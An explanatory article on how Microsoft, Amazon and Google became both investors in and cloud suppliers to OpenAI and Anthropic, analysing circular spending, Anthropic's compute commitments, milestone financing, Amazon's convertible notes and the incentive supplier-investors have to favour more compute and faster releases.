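# Hyperscaler investors in OpenAI and Anthropic and their interest in cloud revenue

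## How cloud companies became investors in AI labs

OpenAI and Anthropic develop some of the most capable AI models in the world, and each lab's main suppliers are among its largest owners. Microsoft holds a large part of OpenAI. Amazon and Google hold large parts of Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. All three investors are hyperscalers, companies that run cloud data centres on the largest scale and rent out the capacity. The two labs rent a great deal of it, so some of the money that a hyperscaler invests in a lab comes back as cloud revenue. An owner that also supplies the lab is a supplier-investor. Unlike an ordinary shareholder, it has an interest in the lab's growth because of its cloud sales as well as its stake.

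### Why labs need so much compute

Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity needed to train and run AI models. To train a model, a lab repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well, which can take thousands of specialised chips months. Running the finished model for customers, called inference, uses additional compute for every request. The chips also need buildings, cooling, electricity and very fast networks between them.

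Labs buy so much compute because more of it has so far produced better models. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, obtained internal documents from all five companies for *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). In one, a hyperscaler wrote that the quality of results now depended mostly on how much computing went into training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

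Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). About 80% of that spending was for work that customers were not yet paying for. Anthropic's revenue can now cover its compute costs, which were $5.6 billion in the second quarter against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). A lab without a product cannot cover such costs from revenue, and OpenAI had almost no product in 2019.

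OpenAI (2019) explained that it chose to pay for computing by taking $1 billion from Microsoft and licensing some of its own technology, because building a product, the obvious way to raise the money, would have changed the lab's focus. Few other investors could have offered as much. The FTC staff noted that Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in a single quarter of 2024, more than it had put into OpenAI in five years. Hyperscalers could also supply the computing itself. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, and at the time of the FTC study a lab could use those chips only by renting them from the company that designed them. Hyperscalers also gave their partners discounts, some of them much larger than the ones they advertised.

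### Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and first ran its research on Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), under a contract that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. The technology news site GeekWire reconstructed this early history from more than 200 documents, many of them exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2016 Microsoft won the account by donating $50 million of computing over three years. As a non-profit, OpenAI had no shares to give in return. Microsoft wanted prestige for its own cloud, Azure, which was competing with AWS for customers.

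In 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, advised against it: "I won't take a complete bath to do it." OpenAI took the project to Google.

By 2019 OpenAI had set up a company under the non-profit that could take in investors and pay them a limited profit. Microsoft had become alarmed by Google's lead in AI. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, argued in a memo to the board that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", a customer so demanding that it would reveal what Microsoft had to build, as GeekWire reported from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. The board approved $1 billion, and in exchange Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got a commercial licence to its technology. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more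 from Azure revenue than from any capped return on the investment. Cloud sales were therefore part of the argument for investing from the start, although Musk's lawyers selected these exhibits to support their case, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the reason for the deal was the gap with Google.

Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI in 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023, for a total of $13 billion. In return it received an unusual claim on OpenAI's profits, capped at a reported $92 billion. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of that amount, although Nadella said in court that the return could just as easily have been zero, according to GeekWire. When the British competition authority began to look at the relationship, Microsoft said it was not a shareholder, as Bass and Nylen reported in *Microsoft says it's not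 an OpenAI shareholder* (2023).

The restructuring of 28 October 2025 replaced this claim with a shareholding and removed the ceiling. OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, according to OpenAI (2025). OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, while Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. Six days later, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns a minority of the shares but still controls the company, Fortune reported.

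### Google, Amazon and Anthropic

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees including Amodei, reached the same bargain faster. Google quietly invested $300 million in late 2022, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. It got a reported 10 percent of the company and became its "preferred cloud provider", as Meyer noted in *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic's new AI BFF* (2023). In September 2023 Amazon promised up to $4 billion, starting with $1.25 billion, and AWS became the "primary" provider. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* that training the best models takes extensive computing power, the same reason OpenAI had given four years earlier. Amazon would supply both money and chips. In November 2024 Amazon announced that it was investing another $4 billion and that Anthropic had agreed to train its future models on Amazon's own chips.

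According to public reports, by January 2025 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The labs had in turn promised to spend money with their investors. Anthropic had pledged to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting any commitment tied to Amazon's second $4 billion investment, and at least $3 billion with Google, which was more than Google had invested. The FTC staff called this pattern "circular spending"; it is also commonly called circular finance. One hyperscaler had said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and its cloud contract. Internal documents suggested to the staff that several of the companies saw the two as linked, and one company listed the large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

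Amazon and Google both received non-voting shares in Anthropic, which give them a stake in the company's value but no ordinary vote. Both promised Anthropic far larger sums in 2026, and Microsoft committed $5 billion to it in late 2025, as Nolan reported in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026).

### Cash and cloud credits

A hyperscaler can pay for its stake in cash or in credits for its own cloud. Accounts conflict on which Microsoft used for its 2019 investment in OpenAI. A Microsoft spokesman told TechTarget that none of the $1 billion would be Azure credits, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman also described it as cash, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). Kevin McLaughlin and Aaron Holmes of The Information later saw internal data showing that OpenAI had brought Azure hardly any revenue, because the deal included so many credits that the lab trained its models almost for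 free. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft paid the $1 billion in cash and granted credits on top, but nobody has published the terms that would confirm this.

Cloud credits played a clearer role in the 2023 round. Albergotti found in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment* (2023) that by November of that year Microsoft had wired only a fraction of the money, and that a significant portion of the funding was cloud compute, released in stages. A lab can spend credits only on the investor's cloud, whereas it can spend cash on a rival cloud if its contract allows. Releasing the credits in stages also means the investor keeps leverage over the lab until the last of them arrive.

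### What a $10 billion investment costs the supplier

To use invented figures, suppose a hyperscaler buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab, and the lab spends all the money on that hyperscaler's cloud over the next few years. Suppose each dollar of compute sold costs the hyperscaler 60 cents in chips, buildings, power and staff.

| Step | Supplier's cash | Lab's cash | What the supplier records |
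|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier buys shares | −$10 billion | +$10 billion | An investment of $10 billion |
| Supplier builds and runs the capacity | −$6 billion | no change | Costs of $6 billion |
| Lab pays for the compute | +$10 billion | −$10 billion | Revenue of $10 billion |
| Result | −$6 billion | zero | A $4 billion cloud profit, and the shares |

The supplier nominally paid $10 billion for its shares, but it actually spent $6 billion, on chips and electricity. Talk of money going round in a circle can wrongly suggest that the shares were free. If the supplier had paid in credits instead, it would have spent the same $6 billion and held the same shares, though it might have reported far less revenue.

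More generally, let *I* be the investment, *s* the fraction of it that the lab spends with the supplier, and *c* the cost of providing one dollar's worth of compute. Then

net outlay = *I* × [1 − *s*(1 − *c*)].

If the lab does half its spending elsewhere, the supplier's outlay rises from $6 billion to $8 billion. If the lab buys everything from the supplier, but at a discount so large that the supplier spends 90 cents to provide each dollar of sales, the outlay is $9 billion.

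This assumes that the investment brings the supplier business it would not otherwise have had. If the lab would have rented the same machines with someone else's money, or the supplier could have sold the capacity to another customer at the same price, the supplier would have earned the $4 billion profit anyway and the shares cost the full $10 billion. Nadella described something close to this when he testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce capacity from its own AI teams. But demand from other customers also protects the supplier. One hyperscaler noted in its internal documents that it could resell the infrastructure or use it internally if its lab ran out of money.

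The infrastructure can cost a cloud company far more than its shares in an AI lab. Michael Wetter, who works on corporate deals at Microsoft, testified in 2026 that the company's total spending on OpenAI would exceed $100 billion by the end of June, counting its $13 billion of investment commitments, the Azure infrastructure and the cost of hosting. He put direct revenue from the partnership at about $9.5 billion up to March 2025. A wider count by The Information, which includes sales of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, came to more than $30 billion for 2023 to 2025. Subtracting either revenue figure from the spending would not give Microsoft's loss, because the periods differ and data centres go on earning for years.

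The simple cycle also describes the early years, when investors' money was more important, better than it describes the present. The economist Dean Baker argues in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (2026) that a substantial portion of what Anthropic pays Amazon and Google for compute comes from those two companies, either directly or through other investors persuaded by their backing. But Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion of it, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and its revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 exceeded its whole compute bill. Customers' money can therefore cover the present bills, though investors' money still helps Anthropic sign contracts for capacity it will need years from now.

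### The owner of the whole market

Compute and AI models are complementary goods, like petrol and cars. When one becomes cheaper or better, people want more of the other. A better model attracts more users, and serving them takes more compute, so a company that sells compute can gain from better models even if it owns no part of the labs that make them.

A universal owner is an investor, such as a pension fund or an index fund, that holds shares in nearly every listed company. It depends more on the economy as a whole than on any one company, and when one of its companies harms another, it shares in both the gain and the damage.

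Economists call such damage an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction. If a lab earns an extra $1 billion by releasing a model early, but a flaw in the model costs other listed companies $3 billion, an investor who owns only the lab is better off. A fund that owns 1 percent of every company, including the lab, gains $10 million and loses $30 million. Neither calculation includes harm to people who own no shares.

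Spreading money across many companies protects an investor when one of them fails, but it gives little protection against systemic risk, the risk of a loss that hits most of the economy at once. With AI, systemic risk can mean a catastrophe that the technology causes, such as an attack that disables power grids, or a financial crisis, for example if lending dries up after data centre investments disappoint. A decision by a lab or its investors can raise one of these risks without changing the other.

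A pension fund that owns shares across the whole market gains from an AI lab's profits but also bears part of any damage the lab does to other companies. Amazon shares in Anthropic's profits and also sells Anthropic computing, and those sales grow with the size of the models and the number of people who use them. Amazon may therefore want different things from a lab than the pension fund does.

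## What the current contracts say

Anthropic had to publish the main terms of its deals with Amazon, Google and Microsoft before it could list its shares. OpenAI has not listed, so most of what outsiders know about its contract with Microsoft comes from short joint announcements and press reports.

The Anthropic figures are more detailed, but some of them changed in the weeks before the listing. The company filed the first public version of its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October. It amended the document on 2, 10 and 17 November and issued the final prospectus on 19 November. In that time, the minimum that Anthropic must spend rose from $114.5 billion to about $121.3 billion with Google and from $44.9 billion to $47.2 billion with Microsoft. Press articles give different numbers depending on when they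 appeared. The table uses the latest figures.

| Investor and lab | Stake | Money invested | What the lab has agreed to spend with the investor | End date | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | Roughly 27% in October 2025, possibly less now | About $13 billion | $250 billion on Azure | Not announced | Microsoft gets a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and a licence through 2032 |
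| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6%, or 23.6% if all its notes became shares | About $18 billion | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones; ownership cap of 12% |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4% | About $33 billion | At least about $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Probably up to $10 billion more, partly dependent on revenue; ownership cap of 14.99% |
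| Microsoft in Anthropic | 0.09% bought at the listing, plus any earlier holding | $1 billion at the listing; $5 billion promised in 2025 | At least $47.2 billion | June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

### Microsoft and OpenAI

In October 2025, Microsoft received roughly 27 percent of OpenAI's commercial arm, counting all claims on it, including those of employees and the OpenAI Foundation. Microsoft would have held 32.5 percent if OpenAI had not recently raised money from others, according to OpenAI.

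The 27 percent figure may be out of date. OpenAI raised $122 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the news aggregator Particle News, which put Microsoft's stake at 26.79 percent. Issuing new shares reduces the percentage held by owners who don't buy any, so if Microsoft held 26.79 percent before that round and bought none of the new shares, it now holds about 23 percent.

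The October 2025 agreement also made several of Microsoft's rights depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. OpenAI would declare that it had reached AGI, and a panel of independent experts would check the claim. Until the panel confirmed it, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, received a share of OpenAI's revenue, and was the only cloud provider that could host OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build its models into their products. Microsoft therefore had a financial reason to hope that the panel would be slow to agree.

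The two companies dropped that condition on 27 April 2026. Under the amended terms that Microsoft (2026) published, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, regardless of its technological progress, subject to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. It keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now also license them to others. Some press accounts are imprecise about these dates. Heise's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership*, for example, says the revenue share expires "from 2030", but under the companies' published terms the payments continue through that year.

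The amendment also ended Azure's exclusivity, so OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Azure remains its primary cloud, and new products appear there first unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud by then. The new terms therefore partly reflect what it was already doing.

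Neither company announced the percentage or the cap. Heise reports that the percentage is 20%. Particle News reports that the cap is $38 billion, but this figure is less reliable. If both numbers are right, the payments will stop once OpenAI has earned $190 billion of the revenue that counts towards the cap. After that, Microsoft will gain from OpenAI's growth only through its shares, its cloud sales and the products it builds on OpenAI's models.

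The April announcement did not mention OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of Azure services, but Particle News reported that it still stands. The companies did not announce when the contract ends, how OpenAI could get out of it, or whether OpenAI must pay for capacity it does not use. The $250 billion is larger than any of Anthropic's commitments to a hyperscaler, but it may be less binding.

### What Anthropic must spend

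Under a minimum spending commitment, a customer pays a set sum whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic has signed one with each of the three hyperscalers. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, set out their terms from the amended prospectus of 2 November:

- **Google:** Anthropic signed in March 2026, and the two companies amended the contract several times up to October. It runs from April 2026 to July 2033.
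- **Amazon:** Anthropic signed in April 2026, and the contract runs from May 2026 to April 2036.
- **Microsoft:** Anthropic signed in November 2025, but the contract started only in November 2026. It runs to June 2033.

The final prospectus confirmed the minimums for Google and Amazon, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The higher minimum of $47.2 billion for Microsoft is also from the final prospectus, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Spread evenly over each contract, the three minimums come to about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11 billion for Amazon and $7 billion for Microsoft. Actual payments will probably be uneven because the hyperscalers are still building some of the capacity.

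If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, which is known as a true-up. Suppose the minimum for some period is $12 billion and Anthropic uses only $9 billion worth of computing. It pays for the $9 billion and owes another $3 billion. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) notes that some adjustments and exceptions apply. When a lab is below its minimum, training a smaller model or delaying a release doesn't change the total it owes its supplier under the contract.

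Anthropic has very few ways to end its three contracts. It can end any of them if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. It can also cancel individual blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, which could prove useful because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late. Neither weak demand for Anthropic's models nor a decision by Anthropic to slow down would allow it to end any of the contracts.

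Anthropic's contracts with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI are much less binding. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing over terms that run into 2029, about as much as its minimum with Google. But either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Adding such sums to the hyperscalers' minimums would overstate what Anthropic must pay.

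The commitment to Google may also grow. Anthropic has agreed to buy more computing capacity on Google's AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), from several suppliers, including Google, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for this capacity, depending on prices, how much capacity arrives and whether the parties meet certain conditions. It left this estimate out of its table of contractual commitments. An earlier press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years. Zinner could not establish whether that figure and the minimum in the prospectus refer to the same agreements.

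Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure total $895.4 billion, of which the three hyperscalers' minimums make up about 31 percent. It must pay $69.8 billion of this in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. Extra short-term computing pushed it from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

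The value of these contracts depends on the customer's ability to pay. Anthropic's reserves of $131.9 billion, excluding the money from the listing, are enough to cover the next year's bills even if its revenue stops growing. Its ability to make the payments due in the 2030s depends much more on growth, because reserves of that size would not cover them for long.

### Money that arrives at milestones

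Amazon and Google have also promised Anthropic further investment that it can draw on only when it meets agreed targets. This is milestone financing.

Under a March 2026 agreement, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred shares and committed up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. To draw on this money, Anthropic must meet conditions under certain computing contracts with other companies and targets for its revenue over the previous 12 months. Google can defer the part of the money that depends on revenue. Anthropic had drawn none of the $20 billion by the end of June, according to Zinner.

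Amazon signed its agreement in April. It bought about $5 billion of the same kind of shares and promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion. Amazon's milestones concern compute capacity under its commercial agreements with Anthropic, so its investment depends directly on the growth of its business with Anthropic. Anthropic could meet Google's revenue targets, by contrast, by selling models that run on a competitor's cloud.

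These amounts are smaller than the ones announced in the spring. Fortune (2026) reported that Google had committed $10 billion immediately and another $30 billion if milestones were met. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) described $5 billion from Amazon immediately and up to $20 billion later, along with a plan for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity.

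This is probably because some of the promised money had already arrived. Anthropic's next funding round, Series H, included $15 billion that hyperscalers had committed earlier, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. If $10 billion of that came from Google and $5 billion from Amazon, Google's remaining commitment would be exactly $20 billion and Amazon's exactly $15 billion. The totals invested are also consistent with this split. Amazon had promised $8 billion by the end of 2024, and two further payments of $5 billion each bring that to the $18 billion listed in its accounts. Google's earlier investments and two payments of $10 billion each come to about $23 billion, the figure Lichtenberg reported for Google before the listing.

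Google's promise has probably shrunk again since then. Its March agreement gave it an option to buy $10 billion of shares when Anthropic listed, and Google used it in full. That reduces the milestone money by up to $10 billion. If the full reduction applies, only $10 billion of the original $30 billion still depends on milestones.

Outsiders cannot judge how hard the milestones are to reach. Anthropic published the financing agreements with its prospectus but blacked out Google's revenue targets and the units of capacity that release Amazon's money, as Rijo found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). SEC rules allow a company to withhold details that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors. Anthropic did disclose that its revenue has historically exceeded Google's targets, so those targets have probably not constrained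 the company so far.

Missing a milestone would now do Anthropic limited harm. Between $25 billion and $35 billion still depends on milestones, but Anthropic raised more than $100 billion without such conditions through its listing and the accompanying share sale. The milestones mattered far more in the spring, before the listing, when $50 billion depended on them.

### Amazon's interest-free notes

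Much of Amazon's claim on Anthropic consists of convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares, which it received for investments made in 2023 and 2024. The notes still outstanding just before the listing had a principal of $6.2 billion. They convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Together they give Amazon a claim on 1.84 billion shares, at an average of about $3.37 each.

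The notes pay Amazon no interest. Broadcom, a chip company that leases equipment to Anthropic, charges at least 9 percent a year on notes it accepts in place of cash rent. Amazon can do without interest because it expects to be repaid in shares. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November 2026.

Amazon could not convert all the notes at the listing, because its agreement with Anthropic limits its stake to 12 percent of the company. It converted notes into 293 million shares. The rest, which cover 1.55 billion shares, became what the prospectus calls rollover notes. At the end of each quarter, Amazon can convert as many of these as the cap then allows. It could convert more if Anthropic issues shares to others or if Amazon sells some of its own.

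The rollover notes also protect Amazon if Anthropic's share price collapses. They convert into shares at the lowest of the original price, the listing price and a recent 10-day average. If the share price falls, Amazon gets more shares for each dollar it lent, so their value at conversion still roughly matches the loan. If the price rises above the original, the number of shares stays fixed, so Amazon gains from the increase.

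Anthropic must repay any notes that have not converted into shares by maturity. It can pay in cash, or Amazon can choose to deduct the debt from money that Amazon owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. For example, if Amazon held $5 billion of notes at maturity and owed Anthropic $7 billion under those agreements, it could cancel the notes and pay the remaining $2 billion. Anthropic would still owe the full amount for its computing.

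Many customers buy Anthropic's Claude models through their cloud accounts. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest, so Amazon regularly owes Anthropic money. Sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). If the set-off covers these receipts, Amazon could recover its loan from money it already holds, even if Anthropic were struggling to pay its other creditors.

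Amazon currently has little reason to want repayment, so the set-off serves as insurance against a disaster at Anthropic. The outstanding principal is between about $4.7 billion and $5.6 billion, depending on which notes Amazon converted, while the shares it can claim in exchange were worth roughly $128 billion at the listing price. Amazon can waive its own ownership cap, and would presumably do so before accepting so much less in cash.

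### The listing and the ownership caps

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT at $83. Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had listed an expected price between $70 and $78 and a planned offering of 825 million shares. Demand allowed the company to raise both the price and the number of shares, and the offering came to $81.3 billion.

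Alongside the public offering, seven suppliers bought $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Google took $10 billion, and the chip designers Nvidia and AMD took $10 billion and $2.5 billion respectively. Broadcom, the memory maker Micron and Microsoft each took $1 billion, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC took $500 million. In late 2025, Microsoft had promised to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, and it is unclear whether this purchase counts towards that promise.

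The valuation of about $1.5 trillion that news reports gave Anthropic includes shares that do not exist yet. Cape Fear Advisors counted 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the listing, worth $1.10 trillion at $83 each. Including employees' options, Amazon's notes and other claims that may become shares raises the count to 18.1 billion and the value to $1.51 trillion. The choice of count also affects the ownership caps, because a holding can exceed a cap under the smaller count but not under the larger one.

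After the listing, Amazon held 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6 percent of those outstanding, and Google held 1.77 billion, or 13.4 percent. The stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the listing price. Both are made up of non-voting shares, which Anthropic calls Class N. These shares generally become ordinary voting shares if Amazon or Google sells them to an unrelated buyer.

The widely reported projections of a 14.7 percent stake for Amazon and 13.7 percent for Google assumed a share price of $74. At that price, Google's $10 billion would have bought 135 million shares, but at the actual price of $83 it bought 120 million. Anthropic also sold more shares to the public than planned, which reduced both investors' percentages.

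Google's holding is below its cap of 14.99 percent. Under its purchase agreement, Google would have received fewer shares, and a rollover note for the remaining money, if the full number had taken it past the cap, but the final purchase left it well below that level.

Amazon's 14.6 percent is harder to reconcile with a 12 percent cap, since Amazon chose not to waive the cap for the listing. Apart from the notes it converted that day, Amazon had 1.64 billion shares, or 12.4 percent of the shares outstanding. If the cap applied to shares outstanding, Amazon could not have converted any notes, yet it converted notes into 293 million shares. The cap must therefore apply to a larger count that includes at least some shares Anthropic has yet to issue.

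If Amazon converted as many notes as the cap allowed, its 1.94 billion shares were exactly 12 percent of the share count used for the cap, which would make that count about 16.1 billion. That is between the 13.2 billion shares outstanding and the 18.1 billion in Cape Fear Advisors' widest count, of which Amazon's shares are 10.7 percent. Both published percentages can therefore be correct, although confirming this would require the exact formula.

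The 12 percent cap limits how many Anthropic shares Amazon can hold at one time, but it has less effect on Amazon's financial interest. Amazon's unconverted notes gain value whenever the share price rises, just as shares do. If all the notes were converted, Amazon would own 23.6 percent of Anthropic. In financial terms it already has something close to a stake of that size, and it can reclaim the loan if the shares become nearly worthless.

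## The view that selling compute makes an investor favour scale and speed

An ordinary shareholder wants a lab to buy compute only when it brings in more than it costs. An investor that also sells the compute profits from the sale even if the purchase turns out to be a waste of the lab's money. On this view, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a reason to want larger models and faster development than the labs' other owners would choose.

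### What the supplier gains when a lab overspends

Suppose an investor owns a share *s* of a lab and keeps a fraction *m* of every dollar of compute it sells as profit. The lab spends *C* on the investor's compute, which brings the lab a benefit *B*, mostly later revenue. The lab's profit changes by *B* − *C*, and the investor gains

*s*(*B* − *C*) + *mC*.

The term *s*(*B* − *C*) is the investor's share of the lab's gain or loss. The term *mC* is its profit on the sale.

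Amazon (2026) reported that AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of about 39 percent, which gives a rough value for *m*. Amazon's stake in Anthropic, *s*, is close to 14.7 percent. If Anthropic spends $10 billion on Amazon's compute and gets a benefit of only $8 billion, it loses $2 billion. Amazon bears about $0.3 billion of that loss through its shares but earns $3.9 billion on the sale, so it ends up about $3.6 billion ahead.

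Amazon would gain even if the compute did nothing for Anthropic. When *B* is zero, the formula reduces to (*m* − *s*)*C*, which is positive whenever the margin is larger than the stake. Here it is about $2.4 billion. It would still be positive if Amazon converted all its notes and owned 23.6 percent of Anthropic. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is also below 39 percent, but nobody outside the two companies knows what margin Microsoft earns on OpenAI's compute.

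The table shows how the result depends on what the lab gets for its $10 billion. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Benefit to the lab | Lab's profit or loss | Shareholder with 14.7% and no cloud business | Supplier-investor with 14.7% | Lab and supplier combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +2.0 | +0.3 | +4.2 | +5.9 |
| 8 | −2.0 | −0.3 | +3.6 | +1.9 |
| 4 | −6.0 | −0.9 | +3.0 | −2.1 |
| 0 | −10.0 | −1.5 | +2.4 | −6.1 |

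If the compute is worth $8 billion to Anthropic, the purchase is bad for Anthropic but good for the two companies combined, because Amazon spends only $6.1 billion to provide it. Someone who owned both companies outright would approve the deal unless the benefit fell below $6.1 billion. Amazon would still favour it below that point, because Anthropic's other shareholders bear 85 percent of Anthropic's losses. The extra compute that a supplier-investor favours therefore includes some that is worth what it costs to provide and some that is wasted.

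The 39 percent margin is an average over everything AWS sells. Amazon's margin on Anthropic's compute could be lower, since hyperscalers have given their partner labs discounts. It could be higher for a while if the chips would otherwise stand idle. But even a small margin is enough for the investor to gain when the lab overspends only slightly. If the lab gets back 80 cents for each dollar it spends, the investor gains at any margin above 2.9 percent.

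Nobody knows *B* when a lab orders the compute, and it is hardest to estimate for research, which takes up most of Anthropic's computing. An investor that profits whether or not an optimistic forecast proves right has much less reason to question it than an ordinary shareholder does.

### Why more compute can mean more speed

The formula concerns how much compute the lab buys, and a lab could in principle buy a large amount slowly. Speed matters because a new model attracts users, who need compute.

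Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model three months earlier brings a lab an extra $1 billion in revenue. The lab spends $400 million of that on an investor's compute and keeps $600 million as profit. A shareholder with a 14.7 percent stake gains $88 million. An investor that has the same stake and also sells the lab the compute at a 39 percent margin gains a further $156 million, for a total of $244 million. A three-month delay therefore costs this investor nearly three times as much as it costs the ordinary shareholder.

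Anthropic's pricing strengthens the connection. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company has no plan to sell advertising. Business customers who pay according to use supplied about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so more revenue usually means more computing. But the two do not rise at the same rate, and a supplier's sales would have grown far more slowly than Anthropic's. According to Kahn, Anthropic's revenue in that half-year was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers was only 2.35 times as high.

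Compute contracts also put pressure on a company to grow quickly, whatever its investors want. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Its customers have committed to much less. Many can reduce their use or leave at short notice, and at the end of June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. It is trying to move business customers onto multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments. Until it succeeds, the surest way to pay for the compute is to keep releasing models that customers want.

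A lab would face the same pressure if it owed the same sums to a supplier that held no shares in it, and it would also face competition. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's business will lose to rivals unless it "closes the loop" by having its AI systems take over the work of improving AI. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to move quickly, whoever owns its shares. The supplier's interest adds to that reason, but nobody has measured by how much.

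### Partial ownership and tunnelling

Economists use the term "partial vertical ownership" for a company's stake in its supplier or customer. They have mostly studied whether such stakes harm competition, but some of their reasoning also applies to compute.

*Partial Vertical Integration, Ownership Structure, and Foreclosure* (Levy, Spiegel and Gilo, 2018) models two competing companies that buy from the same suppliers. One company acquires just enough of a supplier to control it, then makes it stop selling to the competitor. The supplier's other shareholders bear much of the loss from the missed sales, while the controlling company keeps all of the gain from weakening its competitor. Similarly, when a supplier controls one of its customers and makes it stop buying from rival suppliers, the customer's other shareholders bear much of the loss.

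The compute example has a similar structure, because Amazon keeps the whole $3.9 billion profit on the sale while Anthropic's other owners bear $1.7 billion of its $2 billion loss. The important difference is that the investor in the model has control and Amazon does not. Amazon's shares carry no ordinary vote, and Anthropic stated in its prospectus that a company its founders own has 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. Amazon may want Anthropic to buy more compute than is good for Anthropic, but it cannot order Anthropic to do so.

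Studies of investors without control are more favourable to such stakes. Greenlee and Raskovich, quoted by the economist Gonçalves, wrote in 2006 that a partial stake can align the interests of two companies and encourage "specific investment", which is worth much more inside the relationship than outside it. For example, an investor with a stake in a lab has more reason to build a data centre designed around that lab's models.

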